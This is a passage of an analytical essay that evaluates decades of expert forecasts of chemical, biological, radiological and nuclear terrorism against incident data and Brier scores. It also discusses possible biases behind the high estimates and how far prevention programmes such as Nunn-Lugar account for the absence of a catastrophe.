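The difference between 33 and 38 probably comes from how each team searched the database. It matters far less than the difference between 38 and the 107 biological incidents in the 2017 version of POICN, most of which never became attacks.

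Binder's figures are the best basis for later calculations because they run to 2024 and separate attacks from plots. The table converts his percentages to counts. Some events involved more than one type of weapon, so the rows overlap.

| Type | All events | Attacks or attempted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 456 | 237 |
| Biological, including toxins | 132 | 28 |
| Radiological | 57 | 5 to 10 |
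| Nuclear | 18 | No detonation |
| All types | 593 | 284 |

Terrorists thus made 593 attempts in the broad sense and 284 in the narrow one. The number of uses is harder to establish, because the 284 include attacks that failed before anyone released an agent. START could confirm injuries from the agent in 159 of them and deaths in 65, so there were at least 159 uses. The number of people the agent killed is unknown for 28 attacks. All biological attacks since 2011 have used only toxins.

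Ackerman and Jacome reported in 2018 that terrorists had achieved no unequivocal mass-casualty success with such weapons, and neither Binder's data to mid-2024 nor Bergen's 2026 survey adds one. *Going Viral* also found no evidence of a mass-casualty attack with a contagious agent. Some attacks would count under a lower threshold. The Tokyo attack killed more than ten people, and at least three attacks (Oregon, Matsumoto and Tokyo) each made more than a hundred people ill.

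Tokyo may not be the deadliest case in START's data. Tin, Cheng and colleagues report 19 events in Cambodia, 16 of them attacks, with an average of 12 deaths per event. That comes to about 228 deaths, so at least one of the attacks must have killed 15 or more people. However, their count apparently includes deaths from all causes. They report 980 deaths worldwide up to 2020, while START attributes only 546 to the agents themselves up to 2024. Explosives presumably caused many of the other deaths, as in Iraq.

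Most of the 284 attacks were not meant to kill on a large scale. Opponents of abortion carried out 22 of them, and 26 events in the 2020 version of the data involved butyric acid, a foul-smelling irritant. Only a few organisations, most clearly Aum, al-Qaeda, the al-Abud network and Islamic State, wanted powerful weapons and also had money, staff and time. A calculation of the success rate could therefore use 593 attempts, 284 attempts or about four serious programmes as the denominator, with zero successes in each case.

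The data also depend on what governments reveal. The United States accounts for 21% of all events, probably in part because its courts publish so much. In China, 22 of the 24 events are from 1998, when the government attributed them all to one group.

### Compared with guns, bombs and trucks

START attributes 546 deaths to CBRN agents over 35 years, or about 16 a year. The total is less than a fifth of the death toll of September 11. On New Year's Day 2025, an Islamic State supporter in New Orleans killed 14 people with a truck, about as many as Aum killed in Tokyo, though Aum had trained scientists and a fortune to spend.

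The average CBRN attack was not unusually harmless, though. START's figures give 1.9 deaths from the agent per attack or attempted attack. The 779 terrorist attacks of all kinds in East Asia from 1970 to 2020 killed 1,123 people, or 1.4 each. That region is a lenient comparison, but it suggests that the difference between CBRN and other terrorism lies mainly in the worst attacks. Unlike CBRN agents, bombs, fires and hijacked aircraft have repeatedly killed hundreds of people.

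Chemical weapons also injure far more people than they kill. If the figure of 5,500 injured is right, the Tokyo attack accounts for 61% of injuries from terrorism in East Asia over those five decades but only about 1% of deaths. A group could count that as a success if it wanted to cause panic and crowd hospitals, but explosives would work better for killing many people.

Ordinary criminals have sometimes killed more people than terrorists did with similar substances. In records going back to 1932, Binder found 12 people who had each killed at least five others, 203 in total. All had criminal motives, and he could confirm an advanced education for only one. So killing a handful of people with poison does not require rare expertise, even if killing hundreds in one attack may.

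Some plotters reached the same conclusion about explosives. START knows of 32 CBRN plots that the plotters abandoned, and at least 12 of these led to a plot with conventional weapons. A British couple gave up ricin for a bomb in 2016. In 2017 an Islamic State cell in Sydney dropped a chemical plan, tried and failed to get a bomb onto an aircraft, then returned to chemicals before police stopped it. Binder suspects that some successful bombers had also considered CBRN weapons first without anyone finding out. If he is right, there were more attempts than the 593 on record, and the share that ended in a CBRN attack was even smaller.

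## How the predictions score

No terrorist has set off a nuclear bomb or killed a hundred people with a CBRN agent, so every warning that predicted such an event by a date now past has failed. Warnings that predicted less severe events did better.

The table uses four main labels. A forecast is a hit or a miss if its wording makes clear whether it came true, ambiguous if reasonable people could disagree about whether it did, and unscorable if it had no deadline. The table scores conditional warnings as if nobody had taken the action they called for, which their authors might dispute.

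One forecast in the table is new and comes from Mueller's collection. In November 2003, David Rothkopf wrote in the Washington Post about a meeting of more than 200 senior business and government executives that he had co-chaired. Almost three-quarters thought a major terrorist strike on the United States was likely before the end of 2004. A similar number expected it to be bigger than September 11 and thought it might well involve weapons of mass destruction.

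| Forecast | Result | Reason | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graham Allison, 1995: nuclear terrorism against American targets by the end of the 1990s | Miss | No such attack | No number given |
| Walter Laqueur, 1996: some groups "almost certainly will" use weapons of mass destruction | Unscorable | No deadline | – |
| Bill Clinton, 1999: a germ or chemical attack on American soil, or the threat of one, by January 2004 | Hit | Anthrax letters in 2001 | No number given |
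| Brian Jenkins, 1999: chemical and biological attacks will not be "the truck bomb of the next decade" | Hit | They stayed rare | No number given |
| Clinton, as Richard Clarke reported in 2000: a chemical or biological attack in the United States by October 2010 at the latest | Ambiguous | The letters fit his words, but perhaps not the scale he meant | 0 or 1 |
| John Negroponte, 2003: al-Qaeda attempts an attack with a WMD by April 2005 | Ambiguous | No agreed test of an attempt | No number given |
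| Rothkopf's executives, 2003: a major strike on the United States by the end of 2004 | Miss | No such strike | No number given |
| Allison, 2004: nuclear terrorist attack on America by about 2014 | Miss | No such attack | Above 0.25 |
| William Perry, 2004: nuclear terrorist strike by 2010 | Neither | Even odds favour neither outcome | 0.25 |
| Richard Garwin, 2007: nuclear explosion in an American or European city by 2017 | Miss | No such explosion. He told Congress 20% a year, which makes 89% over ten years, not the 87% in Mueller's article | 0.80 |
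| WMD Commission, 2008: terrorist use of a WMD anywhere by the end of 2013 | Miss | No attack on that scale | Above 0.25 |
| Dick Cheney, 2009: attempt at a catastrophic attack in "coming years" | Unscorable | No deadline | – |

Of the nine warnings with a deadline, five missed and one clearly came true, though a threat alone could have fulfilled it. Allison made two of the five that missed and sat on the commission responsible for a third, so the misses are not five separate failures of judgment.

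Experts also overestimated terrorism that needed no unusual weapon. In a 2006 survey that Mueller lists, the Center for American Progress asked 116 foreign-policy experts how likely another attack on the scale of September 11 was in the United States by the end of 2011. Seventy-nine percent called it at least somewhat likely, including 9% who called it certain. No such attack happened. So misjudging how hard CBRN weapons are to make can't fully explain the failed predictions.

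### How definitions decide cases

Reason's *Remember When 2,000 to 5,000 Al Qaeda Operatives Had Supposedly Infiltrated America?* listed Clinton's 100% forecast among the failures. After a reader pointed out that the anthrax letters fit the forecast, the writer added a footnote saying that he had thought Clinton meant something larger, "but fair enough". The forecast scores 0, which is perfect, if the letters count, and 1, the worst possible score, if Clinton meant an attack that killed hundreds.

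Clinton's forecast of 100% more likely meant an attack of any size than a catastrophe, because that reading makes the probability more sensible. The United States accounts for about 125 of the 593 events in START's database, or more than three a year. Many of those were only plots, but a decade without a single chemical or biological attack was still very unlikely. This favours calling the forecast a hit, but it was an easy one and doesn't support anyone's estimate of the risk of mass death.

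The same test counts against the WMD Commission. Small chemical attacks happen somewhere in the world nearly every year, so "more likely than not" would have been an odd way to describe the chance of one. The commission must have meant something much rarer, and it did not happen.

Negroponte's forecast is harder to score because he didn't say what would count as an attempt, and the known efforts don't settle the question. The al-Abud network was seeking chemical weapons during the two years his forecast covered, but it was separate from al-Qaeda. Al-Qaeda in Iraq didn't start adding chlorine to its bombs until late 2006, more than a year after his deadline.

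### The Lugar survey

The Lugar survey is the best test of expert opinion because it includes numerical estimates for four separate events. Respondents answered in late 2004 and early 2005, so the ten-year forecast period ended by early 2015, or in June 2015 if counted from publication. The table shows how the mean answers scored.

| Attack within ten years | Mean forecast | Score if it didn't happen | Score if it did |
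|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion, by anyone | 29.2% | 0.085 | 0.501 |
| Major biological attack | 32.6% | 0.106 | 0.454 |
| Major chemical attack | 30.5% | 0.093 | 0.483 |
| Dirty bomb affecting much of a city | 39.8% | 0.158 | 0.362 |

If none of the four happened, the survey's average score is 0.11. Someone who had answered 5% to every question would have scored 0.05² = 0.0025, about 44 times better.

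The survey's score of 0.11 is still better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time, but that comparison overstates how well the panel did. If the four means had been exactly the right probabilities, the panel should have expected an average score of 0.22, because some of the events would probably have happened. It scored better than that because all its answers were below 50% and none of the events happened. Low scores are easy to get on rare events, so a score means little unless it is compared with another forecaster's on the same questions.

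Most individual respondents would have scored worse than the mean answer. When an event doesn't happen, the respondents' average score is the square of their mean answer plus the variance of their answers. Scouras put the standard deviation on the nuclear question at about 26 percentage points, so the respondents scored about 0.15 on average, compared with 0.085 for their mean answer. The four who answered 100% scored 1.

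Lugar's summary did worse than the answers it summarised. He put the combined ten-year risk of some WMD attack at up to 70%, which scores 0.49 if there was none. Others then repeated the figure carelessly. Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, collected later references to the survey, including a Bellona Foundation news story whose headline gave a 70% chance of "a Nuclear Terrorist Act". The panel's mean for a nuclear explosion, including one set off by a government, was 29.2%. Scoring the headline instead of that mean makes the experts look nearly six times worse than they were.

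### Whether the chlorine bombs count

By early 2015 there had been no nuclear attack, no biological attack with numerous deaths and no dirty bomb that affected much of a city. The chemical question is less clear, because insurgents in Iraq used chlorine bombs within the ten years, in 2006 and 2007, and these may fit its wording, "a major chemical weapons terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities".

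"No" is the better answer, though a strict reader of the wording could reasonably disagree. The question did not require the chemical to cause the deaths, so on that reading the sixteen deaths from the Ramadi lorry bomb would be enough, although the explosives caused them all. But a question about chemical weapons has little point if the chemical can make no difference to the result. The total of 115 deaths in the chlorine campaign doesn't justify a "yes" either, because it combines 15 attacks and the question asked about one.

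Islamic State's attacks don't change this. Its first chlorine attacks, in 2014, fall within the ten years, but Leitenberg found no reported deaths from them. Its mustard attacks began in 2015, at the end of the period or after it. The one disputed death, at Taza, came in 2016, which is after the period however it is dated.

The answer to this one question decides who did better overall.

| Forecaster | Average score, no events | Average score, chemical attack counted |
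|---|---|---|
| Survey, mean answers | 0.111 | 0.208 |
| Survey, median answers | 0.066 | 0.241 |
| Always 5% | 0.0025 | 0.228 |

If the chlorine bombs count, the mean answers narrowly beat a constant forecast of 5%, but the median answers still score worse because the median for a chemical attack was only 15%. A "yes" on any one of the other three questions would also have put the mean answers ahead, so one different outcome would have eliminated the constant forecast's 44-fold advantage.

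### What four quiet questions can show

Michael Krepon, one of the 85 respondents, checked the survey's five-year forecasts in December 2009. In Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009), he wrote that 2010 would have to be "a very gruesome year" for the estimates to be valid, while admitting that he was "lousy at statistics". He was too hard on the panel. Even if its five-year means were exactly right and the four risks were independent, the chance that none of the attacks would happen was

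0.836 × 0.803 × 0.799 × 0.729 = 0.39.

The same calculation for the ten-year means gives a 20% chance of a decade with none of these attacks. If the risks rise and fall together, that chance is higher, up to 60%, which is the chance of no dirty bomb. This record could therefore quite easily have occurred even if the panel had known the true odds.

Testing whether a forecaster is calibrated requires many forecasts, to see whether the events she rates at 30% happen about 30% of the time. A single forecast of 29% can't fail that test, because it allows a 71% chance that nothing will happen. If independent events each have a 30% chance of happening, the chance that none of them happens falls below 5% only when there are at least nine. Lugar's panel answered only four questions, which were not independent. The record doesn't show that 5% was right either, because someone who had answered 1% to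 every question would also have seen nothing happen.

The panel's forecasts about new nuclear powers are more revealing, because the true answer was probably not zero. North Korea, which first tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, is the only plausible addition in the twenty years after the survey. According to Lugar, 65 of 83 respondents expected one or two new nuclear powers within five years, so most were right if North Korea counts. They did much worse over longer periods. Only eight of 77 expected fewer than two within ten years, and only three of 63 expected fewer than two within twenty. These forecasts are related and come from the same people, but they show the panel overestimating a different danger by a wide margin.

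### A bet that Covid made hard to settle

In 2017 Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, and Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, tried to avoid vague wording by making a public bet. Rees bet that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020. The stakes were $400, according to the Long Now Foundation's *12 Long Bets and Predictions About 02020*. Ostertag's *All We Have Is Each Other* quotes the rest of the terms. "Bioerror" meant an accident with the same effect as a terrorist attack. Casualties would ideally include people who needed hospital treatment, and the bettors would use the highest count from a short list of health agencies.

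These terms cover almost everything except how to establish the cause of an outbreak. Covid then killed far more than a million people, and Rees would win if the virus had escaped from a laboratory. In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), Rees asked whether it was time to decide a winner. In *Betting men* (2024), a letter to the Spectator, Pinker explained that they had put off a decision until Metaculus, a public forecasting website, posted a question on the origin of the virus with a criterion and a deadline, which they adopted. According to Matt Ridley, a science writer and friend of both men, Rees would win if two of 11 named public health agencies said by the end of 2024 that a laboratory leak was more likely than not.

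Shortly before the deadline none of the 11 had done so, and both Ridley and Pinker expected Pinker to win. Yet Pinker put the chance of a laboratory leak at 60%, so by his own estimate he probably deserved to lose. Rees also thought a laboratory origin had become more likely. But Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446* reports that superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, still favoured a natural origin when asked again after two years.

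The bet gives little support to the warnings about terrorism, whichever side deserved to win, because the dispute is over whether the outbreak was natural or caused by an accident. It also can't be given a Brier score, because neither man stated a probability when they made it.

### Questions on forecasting websites

Volunteers on Metaculus give probabilities for questions that the site later resolves. Its *Pandemic series* (2016) included several questions about bioterrorism, four of which have resolved.

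| Question | Asked by | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack with a genetically engineered virus by 2020 | Metaculus, 2016 | 32% | No | 0.102 |
| Terrorist group reportedly obtains a viable bioweapon sample | Metaculus, 2016 | 29% | No | 0.084 |
| Reported theft of a potential bioterror agent in the United States by 2020 | Metaculus, 2016 | 15% | No | 0.023 |
| Bioterror attack on crops or livestock by 2020 | Metaculus, same series | 5% | No | 0.003 |

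The average score is 0.053, about half the Lugar survey's, but a constant forecast of 5% would again have done much better. The volunteers also gave nearly a one-in-three chance to an attack with an engineered virus within about four years, so officials and security experts were not the only people who gave high estimates. But if the volunteers' four probabilities were exactly right and the questions were independent, there was still a 39% chance that all four would resolve "no".

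Anthony asked two later questions in *Pandemic series* about bioterror attacks by 2025. A "significant" attack got a median chance of 50% from 132 forecasters, and a "devastating" one got 15%. Both questions had closed but not resolved by October 2024. If both resolve as "no", the forecasts will score 0.25 and 0.02.

Forecasts of nuclear attacks were far lower. Metaculus' *Will there be at least one fatality due to deliberate nuclear detonation* (2021) shows a forecast of 0.1% for a death by 2024, and Metaculus' *Will there be at least 1 fatality from a non-test nuclear detonation* (2023) shows 0.3% for a death before 2025. Both resolved "no", so their scores are nearly zero. But forecasters could revise these answers until the last day of the period, when almost no time was left for an attack. Three of the four bioterror questions in the table closed at least eighteen months before they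 resolved, so they were harder tests.

Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes a way around this problem. The site averages a forecaster's Brier scores over every day she has a forecast in place, so a late change of mind can't erase an early mistake. Its questions are less useful here. *Will there be a complex coordinated terrorist attack (CCTA)* (2025) lists poison gas among the qualifying weapons, but an attack with guns or vehicles would also count.

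Several open questions will provide better evidence by 2030:

- Metaculus' *Will a non-test nuclear detonation by a non-state actor cause at least* (2021) one death by 2030? Forecasters first said 3% and later 1%.
- Metaculus' *Will synthetic biological weapons infect 100 people by 2030?* (2019) has a forecast of 25%.
- RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence* covers the years to 2030 and counts accidents as well as attacks. An outbreak of uncertain origin could make it as hard to settle as Rees's bet.

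### The skeptics by the same rules

Most skeptics gave no deadline or number, so their forecasts are no easier to score than the vaguer warnings. Leitenberg's 2018 judgment that the threat was "very low" has no end date. Russell Seitz, one of the few doubters in Mueller's list, wrote in December 2004 that September 11 "could" prove so surprising that nobody would ever repeat it. Another such attack would not prove him wrong, because he said only that this "could" happen. Jenkins's 1999 forecast did have a rough deadline, and it is the skeptics' clearest success.

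Mueller is an exception because he published a number. His even-odds estimate, combined with Bunn's rate of attempts, implies a risk of about 1 in 175,000 per decade, which gets a Brier score of practically zero after a decade without an attack. A forecast of 1% is 1,750 times higher, yet it would have scored 0.0001, which is hardly worse. The years without an attack are therefore no evidence that Mueller's number was right.

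Another scoring rule, the logarithmic score, separates the two forecasts more sharply if an attack happens. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what occurred. After an attack, it would be 4.6 for the 1% forecast and 12.1 for Mueller's. The two penalties would be nearly equal after a decade without an attack.

*I Win a Bet That I Had Forgotten* (2024), published on the economics website Econlib, describes a contributor's bet that no nuclear attack would kill ten or more people anywhere by 26 October 2021. He would receive $25 if he was right and pay $100 if he was wrong. Those odds break even at a probability of 20%, which is also the median ten-year answer in the Lugar survey. He won, but then noticed that the bet had lapsed because neither he nor the other bettor had remembered it in time. The bet shows only that he thought the risk was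 below 20%, so his estimate could have been as high as 15%.

The best numerical record of skepticism may be the low answers in Lugar's survey. On the ten-year chemical question, 14 of the 80 respondents said 5% or less and another 14 said 60% or more. If the chlorine bombs don't count, the low group scored at most 0.0025 each and the high group at least 0.36. If they do count, the low group scored at least 0.90 and the high group at most 0.16. On the dirty-bomb question, where there is no such dispute, the nine respondents who put the ten-year risk at 3% or less scored under 0.001, while the nine who said 80% or more scored at least 0.64. Lugar did not link names to answers, so nobody can check whether the people who did well on one question also did well on the others.

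## Why the estimates may have run high

Little of the spread in answers to the Lugar survey came from differences between the questions. Baxter and colleagues estimated the individual replies from the published bar charts and found that the type of weapon and the length of the forecast accounted for only 8% of the variation. The rest presumably came from the respondents' own assumptions, but they weren't asked for their reasoning. When a group estimating the cost of nuclear terrorism asked for the raw answers without names, Lugar's office refused, citing privacy.

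### How Lugar chose and questioned his experts

Lugar was not neutral on the survey's subject. He had co-written the 1991 law under which the United States helped secure Soviet weapons, and he wanted more attention for such work. Dan Diller, who worked on the survey with him, told Baxter and colleagues that it was meant as a "hearing" of experts Lugar and his staff knew.

The answers suggest that the panel tended to share Lugar's policy views. Nobody thought their own country spent too much on stopping the spread of such weapons, and the median respondent wanted to spend 50% more. When Lugar asked what should be the highest priority, 27 named the programme that bears his name, nearly twice as many as gave the next most common answer. Some may have wanted to please him, since he had telephoned several people to urge them to reply. But he sought out people of different political views, and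 a person can favour more spending while thinking an attack unlikely. The panel's views on spending are therefore weak evidence that its probability estimates were too high.

The survey's design probably did more to raise the averages. Nearly all respondents answered nearly every question, although no one is an expert on all four types of weapon (nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological). Baxter and colleagues concluded that many of the replies were not expert views. Guesses about a rare event tend to be too high, because respondents can overshoot by answering 50% or 100% but can't answer below zero.

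Many respondents seem to have answered exactly 50%. On the ten-year nuclear question, 13 of the 79 gave an answer between 50% and 59%, while only one answered in the forties and one in the sixties. Some of the 13 may have meant that they had no idea. Leaving out all 13 would lower the mean from 29% to about 25%, so these answers explain only a small part of the result. Scouras noticed that individual experts' published estimates of nuclear war and terrorism also tend to cluster, around 1% or 50%, and took this as a sign that intuition on the subject is coarse.

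### The commission's missing derivation

The WMD Commission gave even less explanation for its forecast. Benjamin Friedman of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, complained that the commission's report of more than 100 pages justified "more likely than not" only by mentioning talks with many experts. Bob Graham, the former senator who chaired the commission, said it reached this conclusion after six months of deliberations, according to Government Technology.

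The commission's own account of the threat makes the figure harder to understand. It considered a biological attack more likely than a nuclear one. Yet *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism* (Leitenberg 2009) notes that the commission also accepted intelligence estimates that terrorists' biological capabilities were "rudimentary". To put the odds of an attack within five years at better than even, the commissioners had to expect either very rapid progress or a very small attack.

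Henry Sokolski, one of the nine, suggested that it was the second. In a January 2009 interview reported in Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*, he said the prediction depended on a government estimate under which the attack might be a "single letter bomb that might kill one or several people", an "extremely unlikely" nuclear attack, or nothing at all. Graham had defended the forecast a month earlier by noting that the anthrax letters killed only five people but cost billions of dollars. Allison's version for Congress did not mention letters.

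Sokolski had not formally dissented. In a statement attached to the report, *Additional View of Commissioner Henry Sokolski*, he wrote that he had lent it his name and that many of its recommendations were sound. He called it "imbalanced" because he thought the main danger was the spread of nuclear weapons to more states. But his later account of the forecast makes it harder to score. If the commissioners would have counted one fatal letter as fulfilling the forecast, they were predicting something much less frightening than most readers assumed, and the absence of a mass-casualty attack is weak evidence about their judgment.

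### Rewards for raising the alarm

Officials have a good reason to warn too often. One who fails to warn of an attack that then happens may lose his career, while one who warns of an attack that never comes usually loses little. If a missed attack would cost him *M* and a false alarm *F*, he does better to warn whenever the probability is above

*F* / (*F* + *M*).

An official who considers failing to warn of an attack 19 times as bad as a false alarm should warn at any probability above 5%. This may explain why there were so many warnings, but it doesn't explain the high probabilities in some of them, because an official can issue a warning and still put the probability at 5%.

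The prospect of money and attention could have pushed the estimates up. The journalist Carl Bialik, whom Baxter and colleagues quote, argued in 2005 that arms experts have a natural bias towards overstating risk, since a greater risk makes their expertise more valuable and may bring them funding. Leitenberg makes a similar charge about biological defence. He quotes Senator Bill Frist, who had co-written the law that began the new spending and who in 2005 called a biological attack within ten years "inevitable". But a senator who sincerely believed that would also have written such a law. And the largest American federation of life-science societies, whose members could hope for some of the research money, did not mention bioterrorism in the platform statement it proposed in August 2008.

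The philosopher Michael Huemer argues that the people most inclined to worry about threats to national security are the most likely to become national security experts, so estimates could run high even if no one exaggerated. This explanation fits the wider record better than greed for biodefence funds does, because specialists also overestimated the number of new nuclear powers and the chance of another conventional attack like September 11.

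Lugar's median respondent, answering without a name attached, gave much lower odds of a nuclear attack than Allison and Perry did in public. Speaking publicly may have led Allison and Perry to give higher numbers, or the most worried experts may have been the most eager to speak out. But not every public estimate was high. In 2005, David Albright, another nuclear specialist, put the ten-year risk below 1%, according to Scouras.

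Forecasters also seem to have faced few consequences for failed predictions. Allison's 1995 deadline had long passed by the time he was on Congress's commission. In a passage reproduced by the Cato Institute, Mueller writes that Allison repeated his 2004 forecast two years later and again gave it a full decade, although two years had passed without an attack.

### Scenarios and faulty intelligence

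In July 2008 Jeffrey Runge, an assistant secretary of homeland security, told Congress that the risk of a large biological attack was significant. He illustrated what he called the current threat with a simulated attack on Providence, Rhode Island. Leitenberg objected, as he usually did to such simulations, that Runge had not connected it to any group known to be capable of the attack.

Runge's department had also tried to estimate likelihood. Its first bioterrorism risk assessment, completed in 2006, ranked 28 biological agents by multiplying the estimated chance of each kind of attack by its consequences. But dozens of biological weapons experts had supplied the probabilities from their own judgment, and Leitenberg doubted that the intelligence services had much to add, because there were few or no active terrorist programmes to observe. If the experts overestimated the chance of an attack,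 the official risk estimates would have been too high as well.

Vivid experiences may also have influenced the forecasters. Security Management's *Nuclear Threat* says the WMD commissioners were waiting in Kuwait City's airport to fly to Islamabad when they learned that a truck bomb had devastated the hotel where they planned to stay. They told the story at the front of their report. The bombing was strong evidence that terrorists in Pakistan could attack a guarded hotel with explosives, but little evidence that they could use a weapon of mass destruction. Nobody can tell whether it changed the commission's estimate.

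The effect of bad intelligence is easier to trace. American officials said that four countries had offensive biological weapons programmes in 1972, ten in 1989 and thirteen in July 2001. By 2008, according to Leitenberg, the government apparently believed there were six. He thinks the true number up to 1989 may have been four or five. Some of the fall after 2001 could be real, because governments can close programmes. But in 2007 the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency explicitly described work on biological weapons only in Iran and Syria. For China, India, Pakistan and North Korea he mentioned laboratories or industries that could support such work, which most European countries would also have.

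Anyone who expected a state to leak weapons or experts to terrorists therefore probably overestimated how many states could do so. Leitenberg also found no evidence that a state programme had ever helped a terrorist group develop biological weapons, and knew of only about ten Soviet scientists who had moved to countries of concern. Overcounting states matters much less for a nuclear estimate such as Bunn's, which hardly depends on governments supplying terrorists.

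### Warnings meant to prompt action

A defender of the warnings can reply that they were meant to prevent an attack and shouldn't be judged as forecasts. In his testimony to Congress, which the Belfer Center published, Allison asked whether successful attacks were inevitable or whether there was an alternative. Friedman made the same point as a criticism. According to Security Management, he said the commission seemed to have made its claim "largely to change policy by generating alarm in headlines".

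This defence is reasonable, but it limits what both supporters and skeptics can conclude from the estimates. If a forecaster chose a number for its effect, the number is poor evidence of the risk, however eminent he is. His supporters can't cite it as an expert estimate before the deadline and then describe it as only a call to action afterwards. Skeptics can't make much of its failure either, because a number that nobody quite believed is weak evidence of how well specialists judge danger. The unattributed answers to Lugar's survey are better evidence of that, despite the survey's flaws. The commission, however, wrote that it "believes" an attack to be more likely than not, which is how people normally state a forecast.

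Lugar cautioned that his survey was not a scientific poll, but most readers treated its numbers as forecasts. Baxter and colleagues judged that 105 of the 119 later publications they found used the survey uncritically. Thirty-seven gave a mean or median, and only 14 mentioned how widely the answers varied. Diller told them that the survey's write-up focused on the percentages because those would get the most news coverage.

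The commission's forecast also lost its condition as people repeated it. The Arms Control Association and the Cato Institute quoted the sentence without its opening "unless" clause. Graham kept the clause in his own statement but shortened "more likely than not" to "likely".

If Lugar meant his survey to change policy, there is little sign that it did. Baxter and colleagues found only a few federal documents that mentioned it, and none of them set policy. The researchers thought people mostly used the survey to support what they already believed.

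### What the alarms cost

The Iraq war is the most serious harm the warnings may have contributed to. In September 2002, four months after Rumsfeld warned that terrorists would get such weapons from states, President George W. Bush's national security strategy cited the goals of "rogue states and terrorists" to justify striking first, in a passage Scouras quotes. In a speech in Cincinnati the next month, Bush said that Iraq could decide on any day to give a biological or chemical weapon to terrorists, and he warned against waiting for proof that might come in the form of a mushroom cloud.

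His argument required Iraq to have the weapons and to be willing to hand them over. The intelligence agencies were badly wrong about the weapons. After the invasion, American inspectors found old shells but no active arsenal. The agencies had been more cautious than the politicians about whether a state would hand weapons over, at least biological ones. According to Leitenberg, they had always considered it extremely unlikely that a state would help terrorists obtain biological weapons.

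It is much harder to establish how far this fear caused the war, because the administration also gave other reasons, including Iraq's defiance of the United Nations and Saddam Hussein's treatment of his own people. Allison's denial that nuclear fears mattered much is difficult to reconcile with Bush's warning of a mushroom cloud, and it does not cover the chemical and biological weapons that Bush also cited.

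A warning can do great harm even if it only slightly affects a decision to go to war. If the fear of WMD terrorism raised the chance of the Iraq invasion by only one percentage point, Bergen's figures for Iraqi civilians and American troops killed imply an expected toll of about 2,000 lives. That is nearly four times the 546 deaths that START attributes to CBRN agents since 1990.

By early 2009 the American government had authorised $57 billion for defence against biological weapons since the anthrax letters, according to Leitenberg. The letters were a real attack and some of the work may help against natural disease, so it would be unfair to count all of this money as the cost of a false alarm. But more research also gives more people access to dangerous microbes, and the FBI concluded that someone with such access had sent the letters. The WMD Commission itself wanted every high-security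 biological laboratory to register with the government, partly so that officials could assess the combined risk of the expansion. Leitenberg also feared that terrorists would learn from constant warnings how useful biological weapons could be.

Some scholars also blame the focus on CBRN weapons for leaving the United States less prepared for September 11. Hoffman told Congress afterwards that American planning for mass-casualty attacks had largely assumed that terrorists would use germs or chemicals. Andrew Silke, who studies research on terrorism, ranked the "obsession" with CBRN weapons as probably the field's second-worst failing before the attacks, after its neglect of al-Qaeda.

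Stover (2011) tested this claim in a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *CBRN Terrorism Obsession Prior to 9/11*. He expected to confirm it, but he found no obsession in what academics had studied, what policies the government had adopted or what the intelligence agencies had set out to collect. Only the rhetoric came close. His evidence can't show what analysts would have noticed if they had worried less about chemical and biological weapons. But the CIA warned repeatedly about al-Qaeda in the months before the attacks, so concern about CBRN weapons had not made it lose sight of the group. Doubts about such weapons didn't guarantee better foresight either, since Hoffman thought in 2000 that both CBRN weapons and bin Laden were getting too much attention.

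## Whether prevention explains the absence of a catastrophe

People who issued the warnings can argue that the warnings worked. Governments spent billions of dollars guarding uranium, fighting al-Qaeda and watching suspects, which may be why no catastrophe came. Skeptics reply that anyone can claim credit for a disaster that didn't happen. Each side may be right about part of the record, and evidence from arrests, seizures and the groups that governments left alone helps show which part.

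### Two worlds that look alike

A long period without a catastrophe could mean that prevention worked or that the threat was never serious, a difficulty often called the prevention paradox. Suppose that in one world terrorists would carry out a catastrophic attack every five years on average if nobody stopped them, and governments stop 95% of these attacks. In another world terrorists would carry out only one a century, and governments stop none. Both worlds would average one attack a century, so thirty years without an attack is equally likely in each. But if governments stopped trying to prevent attacks, they would become twenty times as frequent in the first world and no more frequent in the second.

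The two worlds would still differ in the evidence they leave. Over thirty years, governments in the first would stop nearly six attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and some of these should show up in trials or seized material. There would be almost no such evidence in the second. However, prevention doesn't always leave such evidence, since nobody is arrested when a group decides not to try because the guards look too strong.

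The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose used "prevention paradox" in a different sense in 1981. He meant that a measure such as wearing seat belts can save many lives across a population while offering very little to each person, since most people would have been fine without it. Rose took the danger for granted, whereas the dispute over WMD terrorism is about whether there was a danger at all.

### The case that prevention worked

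The best evidence that prevention worked comes from the former Soviet Union. When it collapsed, 35,000 nuclear weapons remained at thousands of sites, according to Allison's *What Happened to the Soviet Superpower's Nuclear Arsenal?* (2012). About 3,200 of them were strategic warheads in newly independent Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Dick Cheney predicted that 250 weapons would go astray, less than 1% of the total. Allison writes that none of the weapons has been found outside Russian control, and he credits Washington and Moscow with preventing a "plausible, even likely, catastrophe".

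Much of this work took place under the 1991 law that Lugar wrote with Sam Nunn. By mid-2005, Lugar reported, the programme had helped to destroy 6,624 warheads and remove every nuclear weapon from those three countries. It was also paying tens of thousands of Russian weapons scientists to do peaceful work. Lugar was praising his own programme, but the warheads were gone. Their removal mattered because a finished weapon would have spared terrorists most of the work, and 45% of his respondents thought terrorists were more likely to acquire one than to make one.

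Governments also removed material that a group could have used to make a bomb. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (2026) reports that since 1996 it and its predecessors have removed more than 7,350 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and plutonium from dozens of countries, or confirmed its disposal. In 2010 Ukraine still had enough highly enriched uranium for 15 weapons, but Allison (2014) pointed out that it had none by March 2014, when Russia was seizing Crimea. Prevention clearly removed a danger in that case, because the uranium's security no longer depended on how well Ukraine could guard it during a war.

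It is harder to establish how many Soviet weapons would have been lost or stolen without American help. Russian officers had their own reasons to guard them, and Cheney's figure of 250 was a guess. If it was far too high, the programme prevented much less than Allison believes.

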